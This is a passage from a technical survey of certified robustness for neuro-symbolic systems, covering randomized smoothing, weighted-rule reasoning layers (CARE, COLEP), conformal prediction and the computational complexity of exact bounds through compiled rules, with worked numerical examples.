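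Scale is the other limitation. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that directly verifying the large general-purpose models used in machines, such as language models, faces severe problems of scale and specification. They propose to verify the symbolic parts against contracts, which state what each part may assume about the others and what it must provide in return. Evidence that a large network meets its contract would often come from tests and statistical bounds, and a monitor would switch to a simpler, verified controller when an assumption fails.

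## Certificates for reasoning layers on top of smoothed networks, 2020 to 2024

Solver-based proofs follow a network's decisions and work only for small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), first posted in February 2020, aims to certify the probability of an answer for networks of any size, but its guarantee is statistical and covers a modified version of each network. Yang, Zhao and colleagues describe their work as the first study of certified robustness for systems of this kind. Their method finds an interval that contains each network's output probability for every allowed perturbation, then bounds the answer's probability over all values in those intervals.

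### Averaging over noise

The intervals come from randomized smoothing. Instead of running a network once, the system adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and averages the outputs. If p(x) is the network's probability for a concept, the smoothed network computes

g(x) = E[p(x + η)],

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The average cannot change abruptly, because two similar images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. The guarantee uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For every x′ within an ℓ2 distance δ of x,

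Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − δ/σ) ≤ g(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + δ/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula describes the worst possible network, whose output is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If the smoothed probability g(x) is 0.9, then x lies Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 standard deviations inside that boundary. A perturbation of size δ directly toward the boundary reduces this distance by δ/σ standard deviations. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, implies that no other network with the same g(x) can have a larger drop in smoothed probability under a perturbation of that size. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, a smoothed probability of 0.9 must stay between 0.78 and 0.96.

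The formula does not depend on the network's weights or architecture. Smoothing only requires running the network, whereas a verifier based on linear bounds has to compute bounds for every neuron.

### Rules with weights

Yang and colleagues call their design a sensing-reasoning pipeline. Each sensor is a network that outputs the probability of one concept, and the reasoning layer is usually a Markov logic network (MLN). An MLN attaches a weight to each rule, and a world's probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it obeys. Breaking a rule therefore makes a world less probable but not impossible. In one of their examples, "dog implies animal" has a weight of 10.5, so breaking it makes a world about 36,000 times less probable. "Cat implies animal" has a weight of 5.3, so breaking it makes a world about 200 times less probable.

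A sensor enters the MLN as one more weighted statement. If it gives its concept a probability p, the statement that the concept is true gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)). Without any rules, each concept would simply keep the probability from its sensor. With rules, the probability of the answer is

R = Z₁ / Z₂,

where Z₁ is the total weight of the worlds in which the answer is true and Z₂ is the total weight of all worlds. Researchers call such totals partition functions. The driving system had no division of this kind, because there the answer was the weighted model count itself.

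Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reasoning with a stop sign. Smoothing guarantees only that the stop-sign sensor's output lies between 0.3 and 1, which is too wide a range to establish whether the sign is a stop sign. Two other sensors, one for the lettering "STOP" and one for an octagon, have outputs between 0.9 and 1. Reasoning with the rules that a stop sign is an octagon and that the lettering implies a stop sign narrows the stop-sign interval to between 0.7 and 1.

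A weight of about 2.6 for both rules reproduces this result. A broken rule then costs a factor of e^2.6, or about 13.5. In the worst case all three sensors are at their lowest values, and the odds of a stop sign are

(0.3 / 0.7) · (0.9 · 13.5 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 · 13.5) = 2.33,

which is a probability of 0.7. The first bracket averages the effect of the octagon rule when there is a stop sign, and the second averages the effect of the lettering rule when there is none.

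### Checking robustness is at least as hard as counting

Finding the worst case was easy with three concepts, but Yang and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for MLNs in general, even when the sensors' intervals are already known. They do this by showing that a fast robustness checker could be used to solve hard counting problems.

1. Let Z₁ be the total weight of the worlds in which the answer is true, and Z₀ the total weight of the others. The aim is to find Z₁/(Z₀ + Z₁).
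2. Add a parameter β that multiplies the weight of every world in which the answer is true by e^β. The probability of the answer becomes e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁).
3. Ask the checker whether a small change in β can move this probability by δ or more. Repeating the question for different values of δ, by binary search, reveals how sensitive the probability is at the current β.
4. Search for the β with the highest sensitivity. The probability is an S-shaped function of β that is steepest where it equals ½, which is where e^β = Z₀/Z₁.
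5. This β gives the ratio of Z₀ to Z₁, and the original probability is 1/(1 + e^β).

For the driving rules, with their probability of 0.724, the sensitivity would peak at β = ln(0.276/0.724), or about −0.96. Substituting this value into the last step returns 0.724. The result is approximate because the checker works with small but finite changes, and the number of questions grows polynomially as the required error shrinks. Since counting is #P-hard for MLNs, so is checking their robustness. (A later result involving the class NP^PP suggests that exact bounds are harder still.)

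### A bound that needs only partition functions

Compilation or a small rule set can make Z₁ and Z₂ easy to compute, but one would still have to find the worst combination of concept probabilities. Yang and colleagues avoid this search with a Lagrangian bound, a standard technique for turning one hard optimisation problem into easier ones.

Write wᵢ for the weight log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) of concept i, which can vary within an interval. For any numbers λᵢ,

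log R = [log Z₁(w) + Σ λᵢwᵢ] − [log Z₂(w) + Σ λᵢwᵢ],

because the added terms cancel. Maximising the first bracket and minimising the second separately gives an upper bound on log R. The two brackets may end up using different probabilities for the same concept, so the bound can be too high, but it is never too low.

The separate problems are easy to solve for suitable values of λᵢ. The slope of log Z₁ with respect to wᵢ is the probability that concept i is true in a world where the answer is true, which lies between 0 and 1. As wᵢ rises, the first bracket therefore never falls if λᵢ is at least 0 and never rises if λᵢ is at most −1. The same holds for the second bracket. Each extreme is therefore at an end of the interval, and one evaluation of each partition function gives a valid bound. The algorithm tries different values of λ until its search budget runs out and keeps the lowest bound.

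The bound depends heavily on λ. Suppose a single concept has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and there are no rules, so its odds range from 1.5 to 9. With λ = 0, the bound is 9/(1 + 1.5) = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With λ = −1, it is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, which is exact. Values above 0 or below −1 only loosen the bound, so the search amounts to choosing 0 or −1 for each concept.

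Bayesian networks, which Yang and colleagues mention as another possible reasoning layer, are easier to bound if they are trees. A Bayesian network specifies how the probability of each variable depends on certain others. In a tree whose leaves are the sensors, the branches below a node share no concepts, so their probabilities can vary independently within their intervals. The node's probability is linear in each of them, so its extremes are at the ends of the intervals. For example, if a node is true when exactly one of two concepts with probabilities a and b is true, its probability is a + b − 2ab. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the four combinations of endpoints give 0.42, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, so the exact range is 0.42 to 0.58. Repeating this from the leaves to the root takes four evaluations per node in a binary tree.

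"Exact" here refers to the sensors' intervals. The range for the whole system can still be too wide because the sensors share one image, as the two networks do in the driving example.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on five image and text datasets. They report considerably higher certified robustness with rules than the best certification methods achieve for networks alone.

### CARE approximates the reasoning and smooths everything

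Exact inference in an MLN is #P-complete, which restricted the early pipelines to fairly small problems. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network that passes information along the edges of a graph, to approximate the MLN. Each sensor's prediction is a node, and an edge connects two predictions that occur in the same rule, such as "panda" and "furry". Running the GCN takes time proportional to the number of edges. Training alternates between fitting the GCN to the current MLN and adjusting the weights of the rules.

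An approximation with an unknown error would invalidate the two-stage method, whose bounds need correct values for Z₁ and Z₂. CARE instead treats sensors and reasoning together as one classifier and smooths the whole classifier. The program adds noise to the image, runs all the sensors and the GCN, and records the final class. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed system returns the most frequent class, and its answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

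R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula holds for any classifier, so errors in the approximate reasoning do not invalidate the certificate. However, the certificate covers the GCN's answer, which may differ from the MLN's and may break the rules. It also covers only the predicted class, whereas Yang and colleagues bound the answer's probability.

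Smoothing the whole system gives every sensor the same noisy image, so it avoids a weakness of bounding the sensors separately, which can combine worst cases from different images.

Zhang and colleagues compare CARE with the best earlier certified defences. In the table, the ℓ0 radius is the number of features an attacker may change.

| Task | Source of the rules | Perturbation size | Certified accuracy, best earlier method | Certified accuracy, CARE |
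|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, photographs of animals | Attributes of each animal and a hierarchy of species | ℓ2 radius 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50, images of words | Position of each letter in the known words | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | Shape and content of each sign | ℓ2 radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | Features typical of harmless or malicious files | ℓ0 radius 7 | 22.6% | 54.5% |

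The gains range from about one percentage point to 49. Word50 is a nearly ideal case for rules because only certain sequences of letters are words, so the system can often infer a misread letter from the others. On traffic signs, the earlier method already reached 83.3%, which left the rules less room to improve on it.

### COLEP and its closed-form bound

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) returned to bounding the networks and the reasoning separately. It kept weighted rules but replaced the MLN's exponential-time inference with probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of weighted sums and products. COLEP's circuits are decomposable and smooth, so one pass through the circuit computes a partition function. A main model predicts the class, and "knowledge models" predict concepts such as the shape of a sign.

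Their example is an image of a speed limit sign that an attacker has altered. The main model now gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, but the octagon detector still correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. One rule says that a stop sign is an octagon and has weight w. Only two worlds have any weight. "Stop sign, no octagon" breaks the rule and has weight 0.9. "No stop sign, no octagon" obeys it and has weight 0.1 · e^w. The corrected probability is therefore

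0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^w).

At a weight of 1.5, the value that Kang and colleagues use in their experiments, e^w is 4.48 and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.67. That drop is too small to correct the answer, since a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would still report a stop sign. Correcting it would take a weight above ln 9, or about 2.2.

The bound for larger rule sets follows from a property of implications. Let π be the main model's probability for the class in question. Let G₁ be the total weight of all combinations of the other concepts when the class is true, and G₀ the same total when it is false. The corrected probability is

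p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) · (G₀/G₁)).

Kang and colleagues require that, within one circuit, each concept occur either only as the "if" part of rules or only as the "then" part. Making an "if" part true can break rules but never repair one, so G₀ and G₁ can only fall as its probability rises. Making a "then" part true can only repair rules, so both totals can only rise. The upper bound on p therefore uses these values:

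- the highest π
- for G₁, the lowest probabilities of "if" concepts and the highest of "then" concepts
- for G₀, the highest probabilities of "if" concepts and the lowest of "then" concepts

The lower bound reverses all three choices. If a system combines several circuits, such as one for shapes and one for colours, its output is a weighted average of their outputs, and the same weighted average of their bounds is a valid bound on that output.

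The closed form is exact for the single stop-sign rule, because the octagon affects only G₁. It is not exact in general, because it can give one concept two different probabilities at once. Suppose two kinds of sign, A and B, are both round, each rule has a weight of 1.5, and the main model gives each sign a probability of 0.5. If the probability of "round" can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the true maximum probability of A is 0.47. The closed form returns 0.55, because it uses 0.8 in G₁ and 0.2 in G₀. Checking both ends of the interval would give the exact maximum here, but twenty uncertain probabilities would have about a million combinations of endpoints.

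### Prediction sets instead of single answers

COLEP applies these bounds to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The system computes a score for each image in a calibration set. The score is high when the model gave the correct label little support. With 999 calibration images and a desired coverage of 90%, the cutoff is the 900th lowest score, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. The guarantee assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that the order in which they were drawn carries no information. An attack on the new image breaks this assumption.

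Kang and colleagues give two remedies. The first recomputes every calibration score for the worst perturbation, using the bounds on p. This raises the cutoff and enlarges the prediction sets, so the 90% coverage holds even under attack. The second keeps the original cutoff and computes how low coverage can fall, which they call certified coverage.

The COLEP experiments used GTSRB with 28 rules, CIFAR-10 with 30, and AwA2 with 187. The target coverage was 90%, which is also the most that certified coverage can reach. On all three datasets, COLEP had higher certified coverage at ℓ2 radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 than RSCP, an earlier method that applies smoothing to conformal prediction without rules, and the margin was large at 0.5. Under an actual attack of size 0.25, COLEP's coverage stayed above 90%, while that of ordinary conformal prediction fell below it. COLEP's prediction sets were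 also smaller than RSCP's.

Unlike local robustness, certified coverage is an average over images. A value of 85% would allow the correct label to be missing from the set for 15% of attacked images, with no indication of which ones.

### When rules make a system more robust

Kang and colleagues expect rules to help as long as their weights are positive. That is too optimistic, because a rule passes on the weaknesses of the sensors it uses. In the stop-sign example of Yang and colleagues, the lettering and octagon sensors had guaranteed probabilities of at least 0.9. If an attacker could push them down to 0.3, like the stop-sign sensor, the same calculation with the same weights would give

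(0.3 / 0.7) · (0.3 · 13.5 + 0.7) / (0.3 + 0.7 · 13.5) = 0.21,

which is a probability of 0.17. The rules would then lower the guarantee from 0.3 to 0.17 instead of raising it to 0.7. If the two supporting sensors share the same lower limit and the two rules the same weight, the rules raise the guarantee exactly when that limit is above 0.5.

Each rule also works in only one direction. "A stop sign is an octagon" can lower the probability of a stop sign but never raise it, so it protects against false stop signs but gives attackers a way to hide real ones. Suppose the main model gives a real stop sign a probability of 0.8. An attacker who leaves the main model alone and drives the octagon detector's output to 0 reduces the system's final probability to 0.47. A system without the rule would have resisted this attack. Rules in the other direction, such as "the lettering implies a stop sign",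 protect real signs but allow an attacker to create false ones by fooling the lettering detector.

Dividing by Z₂ can also amplify small changes. In the COLEP example with no octagon, lowering the main model's output from 1 to 0.9 lowers the answer from 1 to 0.67. In the driving system, by contrast, changing one concept's probability by 0.1 changes the answer by at most 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to fool several sensors at once and make the false predictions agree with the rules. Their argument holds when many independent sensors support the same conclusion, as with the letters of a word. It fails if one sensor can change the answer, or if a single perturbation affects all the sensors because they learned similar features.

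Kang and colleagues also prove that COLEP has better coverage than the main model alone with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. Two important conditions are that the main model is right less than half the time on attacked images and more than half the time on clean ones, and that the rules shift probabilities towards the truth on average. The second condition is itself much of what one would want to prove. A supporting lemma relates it to the quality of the models, measured by the product of the confidence levels of all models connected by rules. At a weight of 1.5, the lemma guarantees a benefit only if this product exceeds about 0.56. Five models that are each 90% confident have a product of 0.59, but six have 0.53. Adding knowledge models can therefore remove the guarantee, although the actual benefit may remain.

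The experimental gains could also come partly from the additional models in systems with rules, which learn from attribute labels that an ordinary classifier never receives. However, Zhang and colleagues report that an ensemble of extra models without rules does not reach the certified robustness of CARE, which suggests that the reasoning itself contributes.

All of this assumes that the rules are right. Kang and colleagues treat the rules as part of the model, which an attacker cannot change, and leave designers' errors to a separate check before deployment. For a rule that holds for only 70% of the data, they recommend a lower weight, chosen by trying several values on held-out examples. They give "speed limit signs are square" as an example of a rule for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, although German speed limit signs are round. With this rule, a correct probability of 0.8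 for a speed limit sign would fall to 0.47 whenever the shape detector correctly identified the sign's shape. The resulting wrong answer could still be robust to perturbations. Certified accuracy would reveal the problem, because it counts only correct answers, but a certificate for a single image would not.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

A certificate from linear bounds or a MILP solver holds for the original network on every input in the ε-ball. A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed system, so the deployed system must also average over noise. The original network may still have adversarial examples near the same input.

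The smoothing certificate is also valid only with a stated confidence. No program can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so Kang and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and correct for the sampling error. If a system has twenty sensors and each interval has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2%. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies lead to the same class, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that its probability is at least 0.99993. With two classes, the largest possible radius is then about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

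The different norms make direct comparison difficult. Each driving image has 230,400 numbers, so changing all of them by the same amount produces an ℓ2 distance of √230,400 = 480 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore allows an attacker to change one number by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.001, which is roughly a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, which is small by the standards of exact verifiers, contains images at an ℓ2 distance of almost 3.8 from the original.

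The reasoning bounds do not depend on smoothing, and both Yang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues note that other methods could supply the intervals for the networks. Interval bound propagation, for example, would make the two-stage certificate deterministic and apply it to the original networks rather than their smoothed versions, but the certificate would be useful only where the intervals are tight enough. CARE in its existing form does not allow this substitution, because it smooths the system as a whole.

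The 2020 work already certified probabilistic reasoning over neural network outputs, including the effect of a perturbation on the final answer, so later methods cannot claim to be the first to do so. However, none of these three systems gives a deterministic guarantee for the original networks by passing one relaxation through both the networks and the compiled rules. A later method can still be the first to do this.

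## Why exact bounds through the rules are hard to compute

COLEP's closed form can miss the exact range of an answer's probability because it sometimes gives one concept two different probabilities at once. Avoiding this error requires searching through combinations of concept probabilities. Suppose a verifier has already found an interval for each concept's probability. The remaining problem is to find the lowest and highest probability of the answer as the concept probabilities vary within those intervals. This problem involves no images or neurons, but in the worst case it appears to be harder than verifying the network.

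### The extremes lie at corners

With n concepts, the intervals form a box in n dimensions. A corner of the box gives each concept either the lowest or the highest probability in its interval. Manginas and colleagues rely on a known fact about multilinear polynomials, which is that on a box they reach their minimum and maximum at corners. The proof is short:

1. Start from any point in the box and pick one concept x. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the weighted model count (WMC) is a linear function of p(x).
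2. A linear function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends. Moving p(x) to that end therefore never lowers the answer.
3. Repeat this for each of the other concepts. After n moves the point is a corner, and the answer is at least as high as it was at the start.

The starting point was arbitrary, so no point in the box gives a higher answer than the best corner. The same argument with "lowest" in place of "highest" shows that a corner also gives the minimum.

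The proof doesn't say in advance which corner is best. Checking them all takes 2ⁿ WMCs, which is 16 for the four driving concepts.

Many rule sets require checking far fewer combinations of upper and lower ends. The sign of a concept's slope alone determines which end of its probability range gives the lowest answer. Like the "if" concepts in COLEP, a red light or a car in front can cause a driving rule to be broken but can never cause a broken rule to be satisfied, so neither slope is ever positive. The lowest answer always occurs when both probabilities are at their upper ends, and no search is needed. The search becomes hard when the sign of one concept's slope depends on the probabilities of the others.

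### Exclusive or and the cost of repeated concepts

The smallest rule with this difficulty is "exactly one of a and b is true", also known as exclusive or (XOR). If a and b also stand for the two probabilities, the compiled circuit computes

a · (1 − b) + (1 − a) · b.

The slope for a is 1 − 2b, which is positive when b is below 0.5 and negative when b is above it. If both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the two corners where they are equal give 0.48 and the two where they differ give 0.52. The exact range is therefore 0.48 to 0.52.

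Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a range ten times as wide. Each of the two products lies between 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, so IBP returns 0.32 to 0.72. A value of 0.72 would require a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 in the first product but a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 in the second. Both concepts occur twice in the formula, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated. Szász and colleagues call this the dependency problem.

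The result depends on how one writes the polynomial, even though the polynomial itself stays the same:

| Calculation | Range for a and b between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| All four corners | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| IBP on a · (1 − b) + (1 − a) · b | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| IBP on a + b − 2ab | 0.08 to 0.88 |
| IBP on ½ − 2 · (a − ½) · (b − ½) | 0.48 to 0.52 |

IBP is exact for the last version because each concept occurs only once, so the bounds can't use different values of the same variable in different parts of the formula. Compilers don't search for such versions, and many polynomials can't be written this way.

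The error grows quickly with the number of concepts. One example is the rule that an odd number of concepts is true, again with every probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For four concepts, the exact range is 0.4992 to 0.5008, but IBP on the compiled circuit returns 0.2048 to 1.0368. Adding more concepts narrows the exact range and widens the computed one.

IBP gives much tighter bounds when the network is confident. If a lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, the exact range of the XOR is 0.68 to 0.82, and IBP returns 0.65 to 0.85. Finding the exact range also requires no search in this case. The slope for a is at least 0.6 and the slope for b at most −0.6 throughout the box, so the corners that give the minimum and maximum are known in advance. In general, a verifier could bound the slopes first and search only over concepts whose slope may change sign.

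### How hard the worst case is

Yang and colleagues had already proved that a related question about Markov logic networks is at least as hard as counting. The result for probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems uses two further complexity classes, PP and NP^PP. PP contains yes-or-no problems about whether at least half of all candidate solutions are valid. The standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether at least half of all possible worlds satisfy a formula. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes the WMC as a more general version of MAJSAT that returns a number instead of a yes or no. NP^PP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in polynomial time if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any PP problem in one step.

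NP^#P has the same definition, except that its oracle returns exact counts. The two classes are equal because an exact count is enough to answer any majority question, and a binary search using majority questions can recover the count.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, published by Manginas and colleagues in September 2025, shows that a decision version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class NP^PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Their February preprint had described the computation of exact bounds as NP^#P-hard, because one has to search through the corners (the NP part) and compute a weighted model count at each (the #P part). That argument describes one way to solve the problem, so it puts an upper limit on the difficulty, whereas a proof of hardness has to show that no easier way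 exists.

A natural decision version is to determine whether some choice of probabilities within the intervals makes the WMC at least t. One can prove this problem NP^PP-complete by comparing it with E-MAJSAT, which *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* shows to be NP^PP-complete. E-MAJSAT is the problem of dividing a formula's variables into two given groups and deciding whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for a majority of settings of the second. It is ordinary satisfiability when the first group contains every variable, and MAJSAT when the first group is empty.

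In the driving example, the two actions can form the first group and the two facts about the scene the second. Accelerating without braking satisfies the rules in only one of the four scenes, but braking without accelerating satisfies them in all four, so the answer to E-MAJSAT is yes.

The proof of completeness has two halves:

- **The problem is in NP^PP.** If any point in the box reaches t, some corner does too. A proposed solution is therefore a list of n choices between a lower and an upper end, and a PP oracle can tell whether the WMC at that corner is at least t.
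- **It is as hard as E-MAJSAT.** Give each variable in the first group the interval from 0 to 1, give each variable in the second group the fixed probability ½, and let t be ½. At a corner, every variable in the first group is certainly true or certainly false. The WMC is then the share of settings of the second group that satisfy the formula. The maximum reaches ½ exactly when the answer to E-MAJSAT is yes, if "majority" means at least half.

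The problem stays hard even though a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Changing one concept's probability by δ changes the answer by at most δ, and the shares in the proof differ by at least 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of variables in the second group. The proof therefore still works with intervals from δ to 1 − δ if δ is small enough and t is slightly below ½. Keeping the rules short does not help much either. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) proves that E-MAJSAT remains NP^PP-complete for formulas in which every clause but one has at most six literals.

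The result has a close precedent for Bayesian networks. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) considers how to change some of a network's parameters so that an output probability meets a given requirement, and proves that one version of this task is NP^PP-complete. The first half of its proof also guesses the new values and checks them with a PP oracle. The second half builds a Bayesian network from a logical formula, with one uniformly distributed variable for each variable in the formula and another variable for each logical operator.

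A robustness proof must show that no corner brings the WMC down to 0.5 or below. Problems of this form belong to the mirror class coNP^PP. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Gutierrez, finds the same class in games where each player has a logical goal and neural networks supply the probabilities. A player's payoff is the probability that the goal holds, which is again a WMC, averaged over the possible conditions of the environment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and the paper proves that checking whether given strategies form one is coNP^PP-complete. The check must rule out every profitable deviation, much as a robustness proof must rule out every bad corner. Deciding whether a game has any equilibrium is complete for a class one level higher, because one must first find the strategies and then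 rule out all profitable deviations from them.

### What remains after compilation

The hardness result applies when the rules are given as a formula. Once the rules are compiled into a circuit, a single pass through it gives the WMC at a given corner. Manginas and colleagues describe the computation as one #P-hard compilation at the start, followed by an NP problem for each input.

This problem is in NP relative to the size of the circuit, which may be exponentially larger than the rules, and it is still hard. *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting* notes that problems with two levels, such as maximising over some variables while counting over others, stay hard on tractable circuits in general. Decomposability and determinism make it easy to evaluate one corner but provide no way to find the best one. The exact method that Manginas and colleagues tested ran out of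 time on sums of five digits at their largest perturbation size.

### Softmax concepts do not fill a box

Even a perfect search over corners can return the wrong range, because some corners may be impossible. The compiled driving rules compute

p = brake + accelerate · (1 − red) · (1 − car).

Manginas and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.9 as an example interval for braking and 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light. Let accelerating lie between 0.1 and 0.4 and a car in front between 0.1 and 0.2. Over the whole box, the extremes are

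0.6 + 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.648  and  0.9 + 0.4 · 0.7 · 0.9 = 1.152.

The second number is not a probability. It comes from a corner where braking has probability 0.9 and accelerating 0.4, but the two are outcomes of one softmax and must add up to 1. If one requires that accelerate = 1 − brake, the extremes become

0.6 + 0.4 · 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.792  and  0.9 + 0.1 · 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.963.

Manginas and colleagues state the exact problem over a box, which lets each probability vary independently, although the action selector in their example ends in a softmax, whose outputs must add up to 1. Finding the true optimum over that box therefore still solves a relaxation of the reasoning layer, and this can change whether a system is proved robust. If braking could vary from 0.4 to 0.9 and accelerating from 0.1 to 0.6, the minimum over the box would be 0.448, which is below the threshold of 0.5 and so would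 not prove robustness. The minimum over pairs that add up to 1 is 0.688, so the system is robust.

In this case, a better formula avoids the problem. The system breaks the rules only if the vehicle accelerates despite a red light or a car in front, so

p = 1 − accelerate · [1 − (1 − red) · (1 − car)].

In this version, braking does not appear and every other concept appears once. With the original intervals, plain IBP on this version returns exactly 0.792 to 0.963.

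For a softmax with more than two outcomes, the corner argument needs a small change. The answer is still linear in the probabilities of one softmax when everything else is fixed, but the best choice may leave one of them strictly inside its interval. Suppose a traffic light is red with probability 0.2 to 0.5, amber with 0.1 to 0.3 and green with 0.4 to 0.6. With all other concepts fixed, let the answer be 0.1 · red + 0.5 · amber + 0.9 · green. To maximise it, we start with the three lower ends, which add up to 0.7, and give the remaining 0.3 to the outcomes with the largest coefficients first. Green rises by 0.2 to its limit and amber rises by the last 0.1, which gives 0.2 for red, 0.2 for amber and 0.6 for green, and an answer of 0.66. The box would have allowed 0.74, with probabilities that add up to 1.4.

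A single softmax is therefore easy to optimise. With several, the best distribution for each depends on the others, so the search is again over combinations of corners. The allowed distributions of a ten-way softmax, such as that of a digit classifier, have up to 1,260 corners for a single image.

### Credal circuits put the intervals elsewhere

Some circuits do allow exact bounds in polynomial time. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) starts from probabilistic SDDs, in which each input of an OR gate carries a probability. The probabilities at each gate add up to 1. Below the root, each is the probability of a branch given the situation that leads to its gate. Such a circuit describes a distribution over worlds and gives every forbidden world probability zero. In the paper's introductory example, the worlds are the sixteen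 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and the rules permit ten of them.

A credal SDD replaces these probabilities with intervals or other sets of possible values. These sets express uncertainty from scarce data, not the effect of an attack. If a value occurs n times in N observations, one standard method gives it the interval from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s), where a larger s makes the interval wider and so more cautious. For example, three occurrences in eight observations, with s = 2, give the interval from 0.3 to 0.5.

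To find the highest probability of an observation, the algorithm works from the leaves to the root. At every OR gate, it solves a small linear program to choose the weights that maximise the weighted average of the inputs' highest values. The result is exact because each OR gate has its own weights, which can be chosen without restricting any other gate, and because raising a gate's value can never lower the value at the root. All gates can therefore take their highest values together.

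Neither reason applies to concept probabilities from a network. The probability of b enters the circuit wherever the rules mention b, sometimes as b and sometimes as 1 − b, so a change that raises one gate's output may lower another's.

For XOR, a credal circuit would have one probability for b when a is true and another for b when a is false. If these two and the probability of a all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that exactly one concept is true ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The earlier range, with a single probability for b, was 0.48 to 0.52. The wider range is also exact, but for a larger set of distributions, in which b may depend on a.

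The same local calculation can therefore serve as a relaxation for neuro-symbolic systems. In a binary decision diagram, every gate computes x · h + (1 − x) · k, a weighted average of its two branches h and k. Bounding it as an average keeps the weights summing to 1, unlike IBP, and takes about as much computation. For XOR, this gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.32 to 0.72 from IBP. For the rule about an odd number of concepts, the range stays at 0.4 to 0.6 however many concepts there are. For the driving rules, the relaxation returns the exact range, 0.792 to 0.963.

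For conditional probabilities in credal circuits, Mattei and colleagues guarantee exact results only if every gate can be reached along a single path. Otherwise, their algorithm may return a range that is too wide, because a conditional probability is a ratio and a gate with two paths may need a high value on one and a low value on the other.

### Compiling in a fixed order

Another option is to compile the rules so that the search becomes easy. Oztok, Choi and Darwiche proposed such a method in 2016 for MajMajSat, a problem in the class PP^PP. The variables are divided into groups X and Y, and the task is to decide whether, for the majority of settings of X, the majority of settings of Y satisfy the formula. Darwiche explains that this takes linear time on an SDD if its vtree, the tree that arranges the variables, is constrained so that the circuit deals with X before Y.

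The constraint also works for E-MAJSAT. The lower part of the circuit contains only Y and adds up probabilities. The upper part contains only X and takes a maximum where it would otherwise add. Without the constraint, maxima and sums would alternate, and swapping their order would change the result.

This can make exact bounds tractable when an attacker controls some concepts completely and cannot affect the others. Suppose a vehicle must accelerate if exactly one of twenty signals is on and brake otherwise, and an attacker can set every signal. This gives about a million corners. A circuit that tests the signals first only has to track whether none, one or more than one has been on so far, which takes about sixty gates. Below those gates are two small circuits, one for "accelerate" and one for "brake".

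However, according to *Efficient Knowledge Compilation Beyond Weighted Model Counting*, constrained circuits may be exponentially larger than unconstrained ones. The paper shows that the order can often be loosened, because the circuit can also test a variable in Y early if the variables in X already determine it. In the driving rules, for instance, whether the car brakes determines whether it accelerates.

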